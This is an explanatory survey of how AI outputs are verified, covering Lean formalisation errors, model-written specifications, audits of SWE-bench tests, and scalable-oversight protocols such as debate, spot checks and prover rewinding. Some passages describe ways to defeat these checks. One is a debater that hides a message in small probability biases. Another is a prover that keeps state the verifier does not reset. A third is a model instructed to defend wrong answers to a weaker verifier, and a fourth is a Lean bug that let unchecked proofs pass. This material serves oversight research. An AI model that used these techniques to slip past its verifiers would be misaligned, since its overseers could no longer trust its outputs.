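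But the user may want to know whether the original argument is right. In another test, ChatGPT-6 received a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT-6 wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. This confirmed that the theorem is true but did not reveal the mistake in the original proof.

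Translating a student's proof into Lean can hide its mistakes, which is a nuisance in teaching. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often the student had made a small slip that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the system revised it until it compiled, correcting the student's mistake in the process.

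The same gap affects research. OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a version of the proof in Lean. Lean's check establishes the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found that some steps differ between the two versions. For example, to bound m derivatives of one function, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean proof uses m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not checked the written step, but they do not claim that the step is wrong.

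### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A mathematician will assume that the set is nonempty, but in Lean this condition has to be written into the statement. The empty set is compact, so without this condition the formal statement is false and can't be proved.

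In a pilot study for the same paper, a leading system changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it translated from graduate-level analysis. The rate varies widely with the system and the material. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites the FormalMATH project, which rejected 60.7% of its Lean statements because of their meaning, although all of them had compiled.

Other faults make a statement too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the equality cases. Lean's conventions can also change a statement without warning. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If a translator introduces contradictory assumptions, the theorem becomes trivial because anything follows from them.

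Researchers ran automatic tests on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The tests produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them a machine could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The total is not a count of errors, because many of the collections are copies of one another and some warnings are harmless. The researchers also found a bug outside the kernel that let one command in older versions of Lean report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

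Comparing each translation with a reference translation would bring back the false rejections. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out that one sentence can have several faithful Lean versions, so it provides no reference versions for its 227 textbook statements. Someone who understands the original has to read the formal statement to tell whether the translation is faithful.

### Specifications that models write

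Proving a program correct also requires a formal specification, usually a set of pre- and postconditions, which developers have begun to ask language models to write. The specification should hold for correct programs and rule out incorrect ones. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) calls the first property soundness and the second completeness, the reverse of what the words mean for a verifier. It tests soundness with a formal verification tool and completeness by checking whether the specification rules out faulty variants of the program.

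Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write formal specifications for 164 short programming problems. A specification passed if a language model acting as a prover proved that it accepts all the known correct outputs and failed to prove that it accepts any of ten incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 28% of the problems.

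But specifications that human experts had written and reviewed passed the first part of the test on only 30% of the problems. The prover probably caused most of those failures, so the 28% is a poor measure of the quality of the model's specifications. A weak prover also makes the second part too easy, because a specification gets credit whenever the prover fails to show that it accepts a wrong output.

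Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied the more realistic case where nobody knows yet whether the program is right. They gave three models a problem description and a program meant to solve the problem, and asked for a specification. A verification tool then tried to prove that the program met the specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should fail verification if the specification is faithful.

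Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification. Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of the wrong programs passed verification, usually because the specification reproduced the program's mistake.

One of the problems shows how copying the program makes a specification easier to verify. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by adding all the neighbouring cells at each stage. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification that requires 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the tool verified it immediately. When it was also given the problem, it described how the diamond grows, and the tool could not prove that the formula gives the same number. The first specification passed because it repeats the program's formula, so a copy of a wrong formula, such as one ending in + 2, would have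 passed just as easily.

Passing is still evidence that a program is right. When GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications from both sources, 25.2% of the right programs passed and 3.7% of the wrong ones did. If half of the submitted programs are right, about 87% of those that pass will be right. Failing is much weaker evidence, since a program that fails still has a 44% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results.

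### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Most coding benchmarks use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Good tests accept any program that behaves correctly. But a test that developers wrote for their own solution may depend on details of that solution, and it can then reject other correct programs, much as a comparison with a reference answer would.

SWE-bench is a benchmark with tasks from real software projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The model succeeds if its change passes hidden tests, which come from the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might unfairly reject valid solutions. OpenAI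 and the benchmark's creators kept 500 tasks that passed the screening and called them SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many faults had survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the 138:

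- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict. The task pylint-4551 asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The developers' own solution included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function with that name. The description never mentions the name, so a working solution that uses another one fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not request. The task sympy-18199 describes one missing solution in a function for modular arithmetic. The developers had fixed three problems at once and the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair and failed.
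- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because o3 would have appeared to solve those tasks. Such tests may be common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests of code, unlike answer checkers in mathematics, mostly err by accepting wrong answers. They cite a study that searched for wrong solutions that would pass and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled.

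OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

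The audit sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests insist on details that the description does not give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably guess.
- Low-coverage tests miss part of the requested behaviour, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

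Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This range includes ambiguous tasks and tasks with overly strict tests, but not those with lenient tests, so it is compatible with OpenAI's estimate.

Before the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have passed them because the tests were lenient or because it had memorized the developers' own solutions.

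### How a faulty checker can rank the worse model first

False rejections do more harm to a ranking when they affect some models more than others. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks and model B solves 45%, but B writes in the style of the reference solutions. The tests pass 70% of A's valid answers, 95% of B's valid answers, and 5% of each model's wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
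| Valid answers that pass | 0.50 × 0.70 = 35% | 0.45 × 0.95 = 42.75% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% | 0.55 × 0.05 = 2.75% |
| Score | 37.5% | 45.5% |

B ranks first by eight points, although A solves more tasks. A longer benchmark with the same faults wouldn't fix the ranking, because extra tasks reduce the effect of luck but not this bias.

A formula that Gupta and Joshi use for training shows when the order can change. Let a be the share of tasks that a model solves, p the share of its valid answers that pass, and q the share of its wrong answers that pass. Then

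score = q + (p − q) × a.

If p and q are the same for both models and p is larger than q, the better model scores higher. With p at 70% for both, for example, A would score 37.5% and B about 34%. The order can change only if p or q differs between the models. In this example, A ranks first only if the tests pass more than 86% of its valid answers.

Models can gain such an advantage by having seen a project before. One task in SWE-bench Verified has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning while solving it included the detail that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. An equally skilled model that had never seen those projects would probably have scored lower.

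Reviewers can detect the bias by regrading a sample of each model's rejected answers. In the example, they would expect about 24 valid answers among 100 rejected from A and about 4 among 100 rejected from B.

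## Proof protocols that consult human judgment

A program can check an itinerary against written requirements. But nobody knows how to write a program that decides whether a contract clause is acceptable to a client, so a lawyer has to read it. Having a lawyer read a long contract in full is an expensive way to grade one AI output. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this example to introduce protocols that check such work while asking a human only a few questions.

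### A computation that asks questions

These protocols model the task as a program that can question an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the program cannot see. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and the oracle is a lawyer. The program asks the lawyer whether each clause is acceptable, then combines the answers into a verdict. A strict rule would approve the contract only if every answer is yes, while a lenient one might require only 900. An oracle could also be a database or a laboratory test.

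The prover claims that the program would reach a certain verdict if the oracle answered all of its queries. Within the model, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, so using a different lawyer as the oracle could change which verdict is correct.

A protocol relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. The sum-check protocol does not relativize, because its verifier needs a formula to evaluate. The verifier chose the number 3 for a slot that could only be 0 or 1, and then evaluated the formula at that number. It could not do this with a lawyer's judgment, which comes with no formula. Chen and colleagues cite Irving and Marshall of the UK's AI Security Institute, who argue that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

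### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed getting round this problem by adding a second prover who argues against the first. Suppose debater A claims that the lawyer would approve exactly 950 of the 1,000 clauses, and debater B disputes it. A has to split the total, say into 480 approvals among the first 500 clauses and 470 among the rest. If the total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong too, and B picks a wrong one. A then splits that half in the same way. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single clause, and the lawyer settles the debate by reading and judging it.

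If A is honest, every number that B could pick is right, so A wins. If A is lying and B is honest and capable, B can trace the error to a clause where A's claim is false. But if B colludes with A or can't find the error, the false total goes uncorrected. Chen and colleagues say debate assumes that both models have an incentive to argue, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. The inventors of debate noted that the last assumption depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

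Debate may not work for complicated arguments, because a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, addresses it under an additional stability assumption.

The original theory of debate let the debaters use unlimited computing power. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs much less. If the person consulted always answers a question the same way, one answer is enough to settle a disputed step.

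Their protocol also has a version for people who don't always give the same answer. It uses a stochastic oracle, which says yes to each question with a fixed probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the steps. A claims that the program approves the contract with probability at least 2/3, B disputes this, and they go through the program together:

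1. A states the probability that the next step gives a 1. If the step is a question to the lawyer, this is the probability of a yes.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1, which neither can control alone. A records a 1 if the number is no larger than the stated probability, and a 0 otherwise.
3. B may stop the debate and dispute the probability that A has just stated.
4. If B stops the debate, the verifier samples that step r times and compares the share of 1s with A's figure. A loses if they differ by 1/(4d) or more. If B never stops it, the last recorded bit is the verdict.

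Here d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × log 100. K limits the program's sensitivity, so if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of approval changes by at most Kδ. A program that asks about one clause picked at random has K = 1, which gives d = 150 and r of about 20 million. The value of r does not grow with the length of the computation, and a tighter proof might reduce it a great deal. But with the current proof, the guarantee is unattainable if a lawyer has to supply the answers.

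### Why one prover cannot handle every task

Debate needs an honest opponent, so a protocol with only one untrusted prover would be useful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation that queries an oracle.

The strict rule for contracts shows why. Suppose the lawyer would reject only clause 417, and the verifier can ask only 59 questions. A cheating prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would if the lawyer approved every clause, so the verifier can't distinguish this contract from a good one unless it asks about clause 417. Nothing in the conversation points to that clause, so if its position is random, the verifier asks about it with probability at most 59/1,000, or 5.9%. A verifier that always accepts good contracts will therefore accept this bad one at least 94% of the time. Longer conversations don't help, because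 the prover can keep behaving this way. In a debate, the opponent would name clause 417, and the verifier could then ask about it.

The theorem uses a harder computation, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares to drug discovery. The prover claims that at least one of a vast number of molecules passes every test in a series. A molecule that fails even one test does not support the claim, so the verdict can depend on any single answer.

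### Spot checks for robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the lawyer would approve 950 of the 1,000 clauses and the program uses the lenient rule. If 50 of those answers change from yes to no, 900 approvals remain and the verdict is the same. The computation is therefore robust to changes in 5% of the answers, and a prover who wants the opposite verdict has to falsify more than 50 answers.

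Their simplest protocol for such computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole program and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. The prover can later reveal any entry, but can't change one without the verifier noticing.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads the program to the claimed verdict. It does so with a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which doesn't require sending the list.
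3. The verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the lawyer. It accepts only if every answer matches.

If the verdict is wrong, more than 5% of the answers on the list are false. Each random check then has less than a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that 59 checks all miss is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so 59 checks find a false answer more than 95% of the time. The same number would be enough for a contract with a million clauses, provided its verdict had the same 5% margin. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 40 here. With 40 checks, the chance of missing every false answer is up to about 13%, and the verifier can repeat the protocol to reduce it.

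The fingerprint is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. It needs more human answers if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, growing roughly as d/ε for d levels of dependence. Another of their protocols needs only one query and no robustness, but the oracle must follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can be recoded to meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect human judgment to meet it.

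Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues introduce the contract as a task in which every passage must be correct, and under this strict rule one changed answer can overturn a verdict. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people. But if the program asks 101 lawyers about each of the 1,000 clauses, a cheating prover needs to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 answers, all on the one bad clause. That is about 0.05% of the total, so the verifier would need about 5,900 checks for 95% confidence. Asking one lawyer about all 1,000 clauses would require fewer answers. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

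In the formal model, the prover can query the oracle, here the lawyer, as often as it likes. In practice, an AI system would have to predict the lawyer's answers, or the lawyer would end up answering all 1,000 questions. If the system predicts 98% of the answers correctly, all 59 checks match with probability 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%, so the verifier rejects an honest prover 70% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need more questions to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5% one. With 500 questions and a limit of 16 mismatches, the chance of rejecting a prover with a 2% error rate is below 5%, and so is the chance of accepting one with a 5% error rate.

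### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint prevents the prover from inventing answers after it learns which entries the verifier wants to see. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prevent this without cryptography. In its protocol, the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls, so the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later.

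The prover computes its full list and a record of the program's run, but doesn't send them. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for one entry. It then restores the saved state before asking for the next entry, so the prover has no memory of the first question. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies are effectively fixed in advance, as they would have been with the fingerprint.

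This protocol works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but not against one that can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. The computation must still be robust, and the number of human answers is still proportional to 1/ε. After a one-time preparation for each program, the verifier's work depends on the input size, the output size and 1/ε, but hardly at all on the length of the computation.

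Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a small classifier in place of the human. The classifier predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The program runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image. Each run answers a question such as whether the digit is a 5, and the program outputs the majority answer. When Guan and colleagues varied the number of questions from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the median number that the verifier had to ask stayed between 74 and 80, and was usually about 76.

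This figure follows from the spot-check formula. The median robustness was about 0.31, so a wrong result would require false answers to at least 31% of the questions. Guan and colleagues wanted the probability that every check misses to be at most 2⁻⁴¹, and with 77 checks it is 0.69⁷⁷, or about 2⁻⁴¹. A contract with a 5% margin would need about 550 checks to reach the same level.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the task didn't need it. As Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate a majority over random views by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. Guan and colleagues had also selected 50 images for which the result was fairly robust. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as running the program directly, and the prover took about 60 times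 as long.

Chiesa and colleagues describe a method that requires neither robustness nor an honest opponent, in which the oracle signs its answers. If the lawyer digitally signs each approval, the prover can't forge an approval for clause 417, and the verifier can check the signatures without consulting the lawyer. This works even under the strict rule. But the lawyer must first answer and sign every question the program asks, so the method saves time only for the verifier.

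### When the human makes mistakes

In the protocols described so far, the verifier is an algorithm and the human's answers define what is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make the human the verifier and assume that the human may carry out a check wrongly. In their example, a conference organiser asks an AI model for a schedule without conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, then picks requirements at random and checks each one by comparing the relevant entries in the schedule.

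Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the organiser does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. If the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model does.

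Suppose one of the schedule's 100 requirements fails. A random check done correctly misses it 99% of the time, so q = 0.99. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passed checks. But any of these checks could also go wrong on a correct schedule, so the guaranteed probability of accepting one is only 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To guarantee acceptance 90% of the time, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks, even if the model's replies were always adequate.

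Several small checks can still be better than one large one. To verify the product of two matrices, a person can multiply them again or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product fails Freivalds' check at least half the time. Under the error rates Zhang and colleagues assume, repeating the whole multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds' checks take the same total effort, but accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The assumed error rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in people.

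Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with language models in both roles, though the verifier did not follow their scoring rule. They told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be chance. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Acceptance by the verifier is therefore not always evidence that an answer is right.

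The guarantees also require a claim that is definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments, so their c describes only how often a person applies a given standard correctly and doesn't cover people who apply a different standard.

### When two communities answer differently

Suppose the 1,000-clause contract is a standard lease. Landlords would approve 950 of the clauses. Tenants would approve 750 of those and reject all the others, so the two groups differ on 200. Under the lenient rule, the lease is approved if landlords judge the clauses and rejected if tenants do.

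Both verdicts are robust, since changing any 50 answers would not overturn the landlords' verdict and overturning the tenants' verdict would take 150 changes. An honest prover can therefore prove to one verifier that the lease is acceptable and to another that it is not, using 59 spot checks each time. Both proofs are correct, because each establishes a result relative to the oracle its verifier consulted. Better cryptography or more spot checks would make each group more certain of its own verdict without resolving their disagreement.

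Robustness does help when the groups differ less. If they disagreed on at most 50 clauses, the tenants' answers would count as a small change to the landlords' answers. The verdict would then be the same for both groups, so one proof would be enough. The verifier can test for this by asking both groups about 59 random clauses. If the groups differed on more than 5% of all the clauses, the verifier would find at least one disagreement in the sample more than 95% of the time.

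Chen and colleagues justify the robustness assumption by saying that human judgment is error-prone, so a result that depends on a few answers wouldn't mean much. Taking the majority answer from several people corrects that kind of error well. If each person independently gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time.

But when people hold different standards, a majority vote is a new oracle that can lead to a different verdict. Suppose 60% of the public judges the lease as landlords do and 40% as tenants do, and the program asks a new random panel about each clause. With panels of five, the landlords' view wins on about 68% of the disputed clauses. That gives about 887 approvals, so the program rejects the lease. With panels of 101, the landlords' view wins on about 98% of them, which gives about 946 approvals, so the program approves it. A prover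 could honestly prove either verdict. The proof doesn't justify the choice of panel members or panel size, though the verdict depends on both.

### Debates before judges who disagree

The stochastic oracle in doubly-efficient debate has a similar problem. It represents the answer to each question by one probability, so a person who wavers looks the same as a public that is firmly divided. Suppose half the public approves clause 1 and rejects clause 2, and the other half does the reverse. The oracle then returns yes for each clause with probability 1/2. The model treats all answers as independent, so a program that queries both clauses gets yes for both a quarter of the time, although nobody accepts both.

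Experiments suggest that debate can help a judge find a correct answer when one exists. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the studies with human judges, many mistakes happened because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

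Accuracy in these studies means agreement with a known answer. For the lease, a landlord and a tenant could hear the same debate and name different winners, each applying their own standard correctly. The theory of debate assumes that one debater is honest, meaning that they argue for the verdict the oracle would support. Which debater that is depends on whether someone chooses the landlords' oracle or the tenants' oracle. Debate could still change minds on questions of fact, for example if the tenants had misunderstood what a clause allows.

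A debater can also influence a judge without lying about the question under debate. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe and chooses true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which was not under debate.

They analyse a simple form of this in the stochastic protocol. A estimates each probability honestly, then adds or subtracts a small amount Δ depending on the hidden message. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest opponent will rarely have grounds to stop the debate, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the program's true approval probability. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the whole message has leaked. For K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400,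 so that product would take millions of steps to reach 1. The leak is therefore a concern mainly for very long debates.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average of A's errors over a window of recent steps, because a constant bias adds up while random errors tend to cancel. A window of 256 steps makes a bias of 1/(16d) detectable. If the claim is true, an unbiased debater then still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with that much bias wins less than 1% of the time. The verifier has to sample more, so the human has to answer more questions.

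The same freedom exists in any task with many acceptable outputs. A model that can return any of the 24 valid exam timetables can send up to 4.6 bits of information (log₂ 24) through its choice, and a checker that tests only validity will accept all 24.

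## Learning which answers are acceptable from examples

Asking a person about every model output is slow, so developers often collect human judgments earlier and use them as training data. Suppose a school's exams officer, who could always recognise a good timetable, retires without ever having written down her rules. Her successor has to work them out from examples.

### Full sets, verdicts and demonstrations

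The successor could learn from three kinds of information, which Hanneke and colleagues compare:

- A full set lists every acceptable answer for an input. For the four exams, the officer would hand over all 24 valid timetables.
- A verdict tells the learner whether one proposed answer is acceptable. The successor would draft a timetable and ask her.
- A demonstration is a single acceptable answer, such as the timetable 1212 from last summer. It leaves open which of the other 80 possible timetables she would have accepted.

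Full sets of acceptable answers are rare. Nobody can list every valid proof of a theorem, for example. Demonstrations are much more common. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model on prompts, each paired with one good response. Verdicts on individual answers can come from an automatic checker or from users who rate a reply.

In theoretical work on this problem, the learner usually starts with a list of candidate relations, one of which is true. After training, it only has to give one acceptable answer to each new input.

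### How imitation can fail

The standard way to learn from demonstrations is to maximise their likelihood, which means making the model as likely as possible to produce the demonstrated answers. Like Transcript Learning, this method is a form of imitation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can fail when questions have several correct answers.

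Their first example has two candidates. The strict candidate accepts only the answer 0 to every question, and the lenient one accepts both 0 and 1. The strict candidate is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0, which fits both candidates. A model that answers 0 to every question in the training data reaches the maximum likelihood whatever it answers elsewhere, so it could answer 1 to all other questions and be wrong every time. A neural network trained only on 0s would probably keep answering 0, but because of how networks generalise, not because of the likelihood.

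Allowing the model fewer options does not necessarily fix this. In the second example, the model must pick one candidate and choose evenly among the answers that candidate accepts. There is only one question. The first candidate accepts 100 answers and the second accepts 101, with one answer in common. The second candidate is true, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. That answer has probability 1/100 under the first candidate and 1/101 under the second, so maximising likelihood selects the first, however many demonstrations there are. The model is then right one time in 100, although copying the demonstrator would have been right every time.

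Maximising likelihood works well if the demonstrator's habits come from a small, known set of possibilities. Joshi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because it requires modelling how particular students write out solutions, not just what makes a solution correct. Copying someone's habits can be much harder than the task itself. For example, if every answer is correct, a learner can succeed without seeing any examples, but it could never learn from them which answers the demonstrator would choose for new questions.

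### Hedging between candidates

Joshi and colleagues propose a method that never tries to predict the demonstrator. It gives each candidate relation a weight of 1 and then repeats two steps:

1. For a new question, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the highest total.
2. The learner sees a demonstration and drops every candidate that rejects it. Among the remaining candidates, it doubles the weight of those that reject the learner's own answer.

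Suppose candidates A, B and C accept answer X, while C and D accept answer Y, and each candidate starts with a weight of 1. The learner answers X, which has a total weight of 3, but the demonstration is Y. The learner drops A and B, leaves C at 1 and doubles D to 2. The demonstration doesn't show whether X was wrong, but if X was wrong, D must be the true candidate, and it now has more influence.

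The learner makes few mistakes because the total weight never rises above its starting value N, the number of candidates. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the candidates that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrated answer. The learner drops the first group and doubles the weight of the second, so the total can't increase. It never drops the true candidate and doubles that candidate's weight at every mistake, so after M mistakes the weight is 2ᴹ. This can't exceed N, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

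The doubling is essential because a learner that only dropped candidates and followed the majority of the rest could make almost half a million mistakes on some lists of a million candidates.

With N candidates and questions drawn at random, the learner needs on the order of (log N)/ε demonstrations to reach an error rate of ε. For a million candidates and an error rate of 1%, that is about 2,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants, and doubling the number of candidates adds only about 100. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, the learner has to lower candidates' weights instead of dropping them, and the number of demonstrations needed to match the demonstrator's performance to within ε can grow as 1/ε².

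The method is not yet practical for large models. If the candidates are all possible settings of a network with 32-bit parameters, log₂ N is 32 times the number of parameters, so the number of demonstrations needed stays manageable. But a direct implementation would have to store a separate weight for every setting, which is impossible even for a tiny network. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether an approximate version could replace likelihood in training language models.

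### When demonstrations are not enough

The bound also gives no guarantee if the list of candidates is infinite. Hanneke and colleagues work out which infinite lists are learnable when each input has at most ℓ acceptable answers. A list is learnable if, for any target error rate, some finite number of examples is very probably enough to reach that rate, whichever candidate is true.

They give an example with three answers, which we can illustrate with a shop that uses an AI assistant to handle complaints. The assistant can pass a complaint to a manager (answer 1), offer a refund (answer 2) or send a replacement (answer 3). Under almost all the candidates, passing the complaint on is always acceptable, along with exactly one of the other two answers. Which one it is can vary from complaint to complaint without any pattern. Under the one other candidate, a refund and a replacement are always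 acceptable, but passing the complaint on never is.

The assistant needs to ask only once whether it may pass on a complaint. If the answer is yes, it can pass on every complaint from then on, and if not, it can always offer a refund.

Now suppose that the assistant learns from the past replies of a clerk who never passed anything on. Each reply is a refund or a replacement, and it would be acceptable under the exceptional candidate as well as under many of the others. To see how badly the assistant can do, suppose the exceptional candidate is true with probability 1/3, and that otherwise a refund and a replacement are equally likely to be right for each complaint. For a new complaint, each answer is then wrong a third of the time:

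- Passing it on is wrong if the exceptional candidate is true, which has probability 1/3.
- A refund is wrong if the exceptional candidate is false and this complaint called for a replacement, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- A replacement is wrong with probability 1/3 for the same reason.

With 1,000 past replies and a million possible complaints, almost every complaint is new, so no method can get the error much below a third. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, because a million complaints allow about 2 to the power of a million candidates, and the bound gives no guarantee until the number of demonstrations is comparable to the number of complaints.

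Hanneke and colleagues prove that a list is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its candidates are learnable from full sets. An intersection accepts only the answers that all its candidates accept. If a demonstrator shows only such answers, the learner can't tell the candidates apart, so it has to find answers that satisfy all of them. In the shop, the intersection of the exceptional candidate with one of the others accepts only a refund or only a replacement for each complaint, without any pattern, so nobody can learn to predict which.

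Groups of more than ℓ + 1 candidates add nothing. Suppose a group has no answer in common for some input. Any candidate in the group accepts at most ℓ answers for that input, and for each of these, another member rejects it. That candidate and one such member for each answer form a group of at most ℓ + 1 candidates with no answer in common.

### The cost of demonstrations

Even when demonstrations are enough, the learner may need many of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number needed to reach error ε can grow as (1/ε)^ℓ, while only about 1/ε full sets are needed. For ℓ = 3 and an error of 0.01, that means about 10⁶ demonstrations or 10² full sets, ignoring constants.

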